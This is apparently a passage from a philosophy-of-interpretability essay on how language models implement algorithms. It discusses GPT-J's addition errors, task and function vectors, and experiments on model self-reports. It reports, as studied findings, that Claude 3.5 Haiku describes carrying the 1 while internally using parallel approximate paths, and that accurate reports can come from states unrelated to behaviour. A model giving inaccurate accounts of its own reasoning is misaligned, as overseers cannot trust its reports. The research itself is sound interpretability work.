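GPT-J's wrong answers help show when a simple algorithm with exceptions explains a network better than an exact description of its behaviour. An exact description would have to include about 1,950 wrong answers. Of the wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

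The helix suggests why these errors cluster, whereas an exact list of outputs would only record them. Because 81 and 91 differ by 10, which is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10, they have the same positions on three of the four circles. A small inaccuracy on the fourth circle or along the line could be enough to produce one instead of the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10 and tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which fits the excess of answers that are too low.

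A different pattern of errors would have called for a different algorithm. If GPT-J never carried, it would answer 81 to 27 + 64 but get 21 + 64 right. "Add each column and never carry" would then describe the model briefly and exactly, so there would be little reason to say that it adds normally but makes mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether answers that were 10 too low were more common when the last digits add up to more than 10. They found no significant difference, so they looked for the fault in how the model turns the helix into an answer.

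It is sensible to change the algorithm when the exceptions follow a short rule, and to call them errors when they are scattered or when the algorithm explains why they would occur. Geiger and colleagues connect this choice to the general question in the philosophy of science of when an approximation explains more than an accurate account. We can't choose by simplicity alone, because a very simple algorithm could fit so badly that most of what the network does would count as error.

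"Error" also has two meanings here. An answer of 81 to 27 + 64 is wrong by the rules of arithmetic, whatever procedure produced it. A failed swap shows only that the network departed from the hypothesised algorithm. GPT-2's sums of three numbers were all correct, so the failed swaps in its middle layers came from faults in the hypotheses rather than in its arithmetic.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

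Geiger and colleagues want explanations to predict behaviour on untried inputs. They give the example of a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, the state that seemed to represent sameness represented, at best, sameness of faces.

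This test only works if some inputs are new. A look-up table with an entry for every combination of shapes and faces would pass any test on those inputs and fail only on arrows. If it also had entries for arrows, and the task included nothing else, no one could tell it from the algorithm by its answers. Geiger and colleagues reply in effect that tasks rarely have a fixed list of inputs, since "judge whether two relations are the same" covers far more than any list of examples. When a task does have such a list, one has to look inside the system to tell whether it uses the algorithm or a table.

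Huang and colleagues better predicted whether a model's answers are correct by examining its internal states. When a model judges a price in lira, for example, their strongest method copies the key state into runs that the model gets right and measures how strongly each run then leads to the same answer. Averaging over the runs reduces the influence of everything else in the prompts. A second method, value probing, trains a classifier to tell the variable's values apart and rates an answer as more likely to be correct the further the state is from the boundary between them.

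The first method assumes that a consistently correct model must be using a systematic solution, which is false of a look-up table. A table with separate entries for dollars and lira could answer every question correctly without any shared state to copy, so the method would wrongly predict failure. The method would also wrongly predict success for a model that misreads every lira price but then uses the misread value in its usual way, because the model's answers would follow from the copied state.

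Successful predictions also don't imply that a model calculates its answers. In Huang and colleagues' tasks about recalling facts, the correct function is a look-up table. A model can retrieve a fact through a reliable internal route, and checking that route can predict whether the answer is right, even though the model didn't derive the fact by an algorithm like addition. The predictions are evidence that a particular internal state matters on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but they don't establish whether that state is a step in a calculation or the address of a stored answer.

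### Learning speed as a criterion

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes defining implementation by how quickly a network learns something new. He thinks the search for parts that match an algorithm's steps has succeeded in too few networks, and that outputs alone can't distinguish algorithms that compute the same function.

His example is a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and add 2, or add 1 and double the result. It might also have memorised four answers. Morrison counts how many adjustments each of these would need to produce a new set of outputs:

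| What the network does now | To learn 4x + 2 (6, 10, 14, 18) | To learn 4x + 4 (8, 12, 16, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2(x + 1) | 2 | 1 |
| four memorised answers | 4 | 4 |

Morrison trained two small networks with the same layout but different starting weights on the original outputs, then trained them further on these new functions and four similar ones. One network learned 4x + 4, 8x + 8 and 12x + 12 faster than 4x + 2, 8x + 2 and 12x + 2, and the other showed the reverse. He concludes that the first network doesn't implement 2x + 2 but might implement 2(x + 1), and that the opposite is true of the second.

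The definition may not exclude a look-up table. If the table's answers pass through one final weight before they become outputs, the table can learn any multiple of its original function by adjusting that weight, instead of changing each entry separately. Doubling the weight turns 4, 6, 8 and 10 into 8, 12, 16 and 20, which gives 4x + 4. Larger increases give 8x + 8 and 12x + 12. The first network's results could therefore come from rescaling its last layer, without any step that adds 1 to the input.

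Another possible explanation for the second network's results is that a network can learn 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4 just because the outputs of 4x + 2 are closer to the original ones. They differ from the original outputs by 2, 4, 6 and 8, while those of 4x + 4 differ by 4, 6, 8 and 10.

Morrison accepts that his definition makes the algorithm depend on the network's learning rule and training data. Two networks with identical weights could then implement different algorithms if engineers would train them further in different ways, even though every swap would have the same effect in both. It seems better to treat learning speed as evidence about a network's organisation than to define implementation by it.

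Transfer to untrained cases would be harder to reproduce with a look-up table. Suppose a network reads the 125 three-letter strings, and someone retrains it to begin BAT and BED with a "p" sound. If one state controls the sound of every opening B, BUG should change too, while HAT should stay the same. Retraining a table with 125 separate entries would change only BAT and BED, and rescaling its outputs to change BUG would also change HAT.

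## Rules a language model states and rules it runs on

An engineer can retrain a network to read BAT as "pat", but a language model may need only a sentence in its prompt saying that a B at the start of a word makes a "p" sound. If the model follows this rule, it also reads BUG as "pug", and it goes back to the usual sounds when the sentence is removed. Its weights stay the same. Language models can therefore have written rules in the prompt and unwritten ones in the weights, and researchers can change one kind without changing the other.

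### Rules in the prompt

The sentence about B is part of the input, so anyone who can edit the input can intervene on it. Changing "p" to "d" in that sentence should change the readings to "dat" and "dug". The model's usual reading of B doesn't depend on any such sentence, and an engineer would have to alter the weights to change it permanently.

Sometimes deleting an instruction doesn't change a model's output. A model that receives an English question with the instruction "Answer in English" would probably have answered in English anyway, so its answer can conform to the instruction without being caused by it. Replacing "English" with "French" would show whether the instruction has any influence.

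An instruction in the prompt can change a model's output without the model using it as a rule. For example, an instruction not to mention elephants might make a model more likely to mention them, because it contains the word. A good test therefore tries several different rules and checks that the outputs follow each one, including on inputs that aren't among the prompt's examples.

Even a model that passes this test relies on its weights to apply the sentence. Every rule that works through the prompt therefore depends on other rules that are built into the model but not stated, as Carroll's story of the Tortoise would suggest.

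### Rules shown by example

A prompt can also convey a rule without stating it. After "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can answer "Yellow", although the prompt never says to name the colour. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that models compress such examples into a single state, called a task vector. They ran a model on the examples followed by an unrelated item, "Plum", and saved its state over the last arrow at a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced its state over the arrow with the saved one. Across 18 simple tasks, models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the saved state, the figure was only 10–20%.

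Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from particular attention heads:

1. Give the model many prompts with examples of one task, such as words paired with their opposites, and record each head's average output at the last position.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show a rule.
3. On a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the right answer's probability rises.
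4. Do this for every head and many tasks, and choose the heads with the largest average effect (10 of the 448 in GPT-J).
5. Add up the chosen heads' average outputs for one task to get its function vector.
6. Add this vector to the model's activations, about a third of the way through the layers, while it processes a new prompt.

They averaged the model's accuracy over six tasks, including opposites, plurals and capital cities:

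| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples and vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten proper examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J hardly ever completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but with the vector for opposites it did so 67.7% of the time.

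### A representation of the rule or a way to select it

These vectors meet Harding's conditions for representing something. Vectors from different examples of the same task resemble each other, so they carry information about the task, and the model uses that information. They can also misrepresent the task in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples that turn each letter into the next one in the alphabet, but inserted the vector for capitalizing letters. The model gave the capital letter 77% of the time.

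The vector may represent only which task to do, not how to do it. Todd and colleagues compare it to a function reference in programming, which lets a program call a routine stored elsewhere. Adding the vector in a late layer had much less effect than adding it earlier, which suggests that the layers in between do most of the computation for the task. Unlike a written rule, which can teach someone a new procedure, a vector that only selects procedures would be useless in a model that had never learned any French.

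Still, the vectors have more structure than the label B7. When converted into words, the vector for capital cities gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". Hendel and colleagues found "alphabet" and "preceding" in the vector for naming the previous letter, though neither word was in the prompt. But such words are only part of a vector's content. When Todd and colleagues rebuilt the vector for opposites from its top 100 words, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%.

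Some of the vectors can also be combined. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the one for giving the capital of the first country and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The result should make a model give the capital of the last country. GPT-J did this correctly 60% of the time with the combined vector, compared with 32% when it had ten examples instead. For opposites, the same method was right only 7% of the time, compared with 25% with examples.

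*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that results like these don't by themselves distinguish a fixed direction that signals a task from an operation that depends on the input. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as from examples, and found that the two kinds involve different, partly overlapping sets of attention heads. Telling a model to give opposites therefore doesn't put it in quite the same state as showing it examples of opposites, which makes it harder to regard either vector as the model's only representation of the rule.

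*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) suggests that separate "concept vectors" may encode the task while function vectors execute it. It also allows that the two could be independent, partly because the heads behind the concept vectors don't seem to affect the answers in the usual tasks.

Research on how task vectors form mostly concerns how the model selects a task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds that the contributions of individual examples do add up, and that attention gives more weight to examples that distinguish the task from others. If the task is forming plurals, for instance, "cat → cats" should get more weight than "sheep → sheep", which also fits the task of copying a word.

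On this evidence, a function vector represents a task and selects machinery that embodies the rule for that task. To test whether the vector also represents the rule, a researcher could add the vector for opposites while asking the model which rule it is following, and see whether the model names the right one.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

When a model explains its own answer, it states a rule that wasn't in the prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, to add 36 and 59. The model answered 95 and, when asked how, said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens.

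Inside the model, they found two paths that work side by side:

| Path | What it takes from the numbers | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| rough size | one number is near 36 and the other near 60 | the sum is near 92 |
| last digit | one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the answer without a carry. The last-digit path works like a memorised addition table for single digits. The rough path resembles the overlapping heuristics in other language models more than the method children learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues found the same components active in the conversation where the model gave its explanation, so it hadn't switched to the school method there.

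They attribute the mismatch to two different kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights to produce right answers, and nothing in that process required its method to match its explanation.

To find the paths, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the model's blocks of ordinary units. The substitute has 30 million "features". Few are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers traced how the active features affect one another and the answer, which gave them a hypothesis about the original model. They tested such hypotheses by changing features in the original model.

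One test used an academic citation instead of a sum. The journal's volume number was 36 and its numbering started from 1959, so the year of publication should be 1995. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active here too, and replacing it with the feature for adding two 9s changed the model's prediction to 1998. The same state therefore helps produce the last digit in very different texts, as Davies's criterion requires of an embodied rule.

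The method has serious limits, which Lindsey and colleagues describe. It gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes that capture a small part of what the model does. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and it uses the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Some of the agreement between the hypotheses and the experiments is automatic, because the researchers hold the earlier layers at their changed values. They regard changes in the model's final output as the best evidence.

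A carry could therefore exist in a part of the computation that the method missed, but the two paths make it unnecessary. Even if there is a carry, the model's explanation leaves out both paths, which are much of how the model got its answer.

A textbook explanation can also be right. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas along the way. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, it would be describing steps it does take, although it also has a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. This explanation would sound no more convincing than the one about carrying, so we can't tell from the wording which one describes the mechanism.

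### Models that describe their own behaviour

Other research has found that models can describe themselves accurately. Jan Betley and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models are aware of behaviours they have learned, and *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) continues this work. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model on choices between two bets, always rewarding the riskier one, without ever describing the pattern in words. If the model then calls itself a risk-taker, it has stated a policy it learned only from examples.

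This is compatible with the result on addition, because "I take risks" describes the choices a model makes, while "I carried the 1" describes the steps behind an answer. Similarly, a person can know they are impatient without knowing what in their brain makes them so. The model's report that it takes risks could be accurate whether the model chooses by comparing the size of the bets or by recognising words that usually go with danger.

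*Looking Inward* (2024) tested whether a model's knowledge of its own behaviour comes only from training data. The researchers trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions, then trained other models on the same data about the first models' behaviour. If the data contained everything needed, both groups should have predicted the first models' behaviour equally well, but the first models did better. When the researchers changed the first models' behaviour, those models' predictions about themselves changed too.

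This is good evidence that a model can have information about its own behaviour that outsiders lack. It may get this information by working out what it would answer and then describing that answer. A model that did this could correctly predict that it would answer 95 to 36 + 59 and still be wrong about the steps it uses to calculate the sum.

### States that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that a model is ready to report. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change to the activations at a given layer would affect the chance of that word appearing, now or later in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts to get one direction for each word. The averaging favours states that the model can put into words in many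 settings over those that lead to a word in just one.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that didn't name the language. They swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a question about the passage.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| name the language | Spanish | French |
| name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
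| continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| judge whether the passage changes language, when it contains a French sentence | yes | yes |

Across eight passages, the model's output followed the swap almost every time on the first two kinds of task and was largely unaffected on the last two. All four require information about the language, but only the first two depend on the state the model can report.

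A second experiment bears more directly on the question about rules. The model can continue a text while keeping its lines at roughly the same width, which requires tracking their length. When it only had to continue the text, no numbers appeared among its reportable states. When asked for the width of one passage's lines, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Gurnee and colleagues then mapped every number in the forties to one in the sixties. This changed the reported width to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

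The answer of 46 was correct, unlike the explanation about carrying, but the state that produced it had no effect on where the model broke its lines. So even an accurate report can come from a different state than the one that guides the behaviour.

In other tasks, reportable states do guide the output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 forms a state for "spider", and swapping this for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 become prominent in that order in successive layers. A report of those values would be accurate, but it wouldn't explain how the model adds 4 and 17.

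These directions are defined as ones that affect which words the model produces, so their link with its reports follows partly from the definition, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The effects on unspoken steps are more surprising. The method covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and swapping number words often failed. Small numbers may be stored in a form the method doesn't capture, so failing to find a reportable state for a step in a sum doesn't show that the model has none.

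A training experiment in the same work gives the most direct evidence that a stated principle can shape behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations when no one interrupted it, although the training had never included the behaviour itself. Removing the new states associated with words such as "honest" largely undid the improvement. The model hadn't written the principles down in those cases, so the cause was an internal state that it could have put into words, not a written statement.

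### Testing whether a stated rule guides the output

A language model's description of its method is evidence of how people describe such methods in its training data. If the model can also predict its own answers to new questions, the description is evidence of its behaviour. It is only weak evidence of the algorithm the model runs until someone checks it against the model's internal states. To find out whether the description itself affects the model's answers, a researcher has to change the description or whatever produces it.

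| Where the rule appears | What to change | What should happen if it guides the output |
|---|---|---|
| in the prompt | replace the rule with a different one | the outputs follow the new rule, including on inputs that the prompt doesn't mention |
| in steps the model writes before its answer | alter one step and let the model continue | the answer changes as the altered step implies |
| in an explanation after the answer | before the answer appears, change the internal state that the explanation will draw on | the answer and the explanation change together |

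Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum after it had answered, so the written explanation can't have caused the answer. If the model wrote out its steps first, they could affect the answer. A researcher could test this by changing "carried the 1" to "carried the 2", deleting everything after it, and letting the model continue. If the model used its written steps, it should add 3, 5 and 2 to get 10 tens, and answer 105. If it still answered 95, the steps might not have affected the answer, or the model might have corrected the mistake. Trying several alterations, including some that are harder to spot, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

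Written steps can causally affect what a model writes next because the model processes them as input. Gurnee and colleagues found some indirect evidence of this when they suppressed Sonnet 4.5's strongest reportable states. Its score on mathematical word problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. They interpret this as the text holding intermediate results that internal states would otherwise have held.

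The features that Lindsey and colleagues found could be used to test whether an explanation given after an answer draws on the same features as the answer. Suppose a researcher replaces the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 with the one for adding two 9s as the model answers 36 + 59. The answer should change from 95 to 98. If the explanation draws on the same feature, it should now mention 9 + 9 = 18. If it still mentions 6 + 9 = 15, the model is probably working from the numbers in the question and the usual way of explaining a sum. A matching explanation would need a further check, because the model might have generated steps to fit the 98 in its own answer. The researcher could rule this out by changing the 98 back to 95 in the text before asking for the explanation, while leaving the replacement feature in place.
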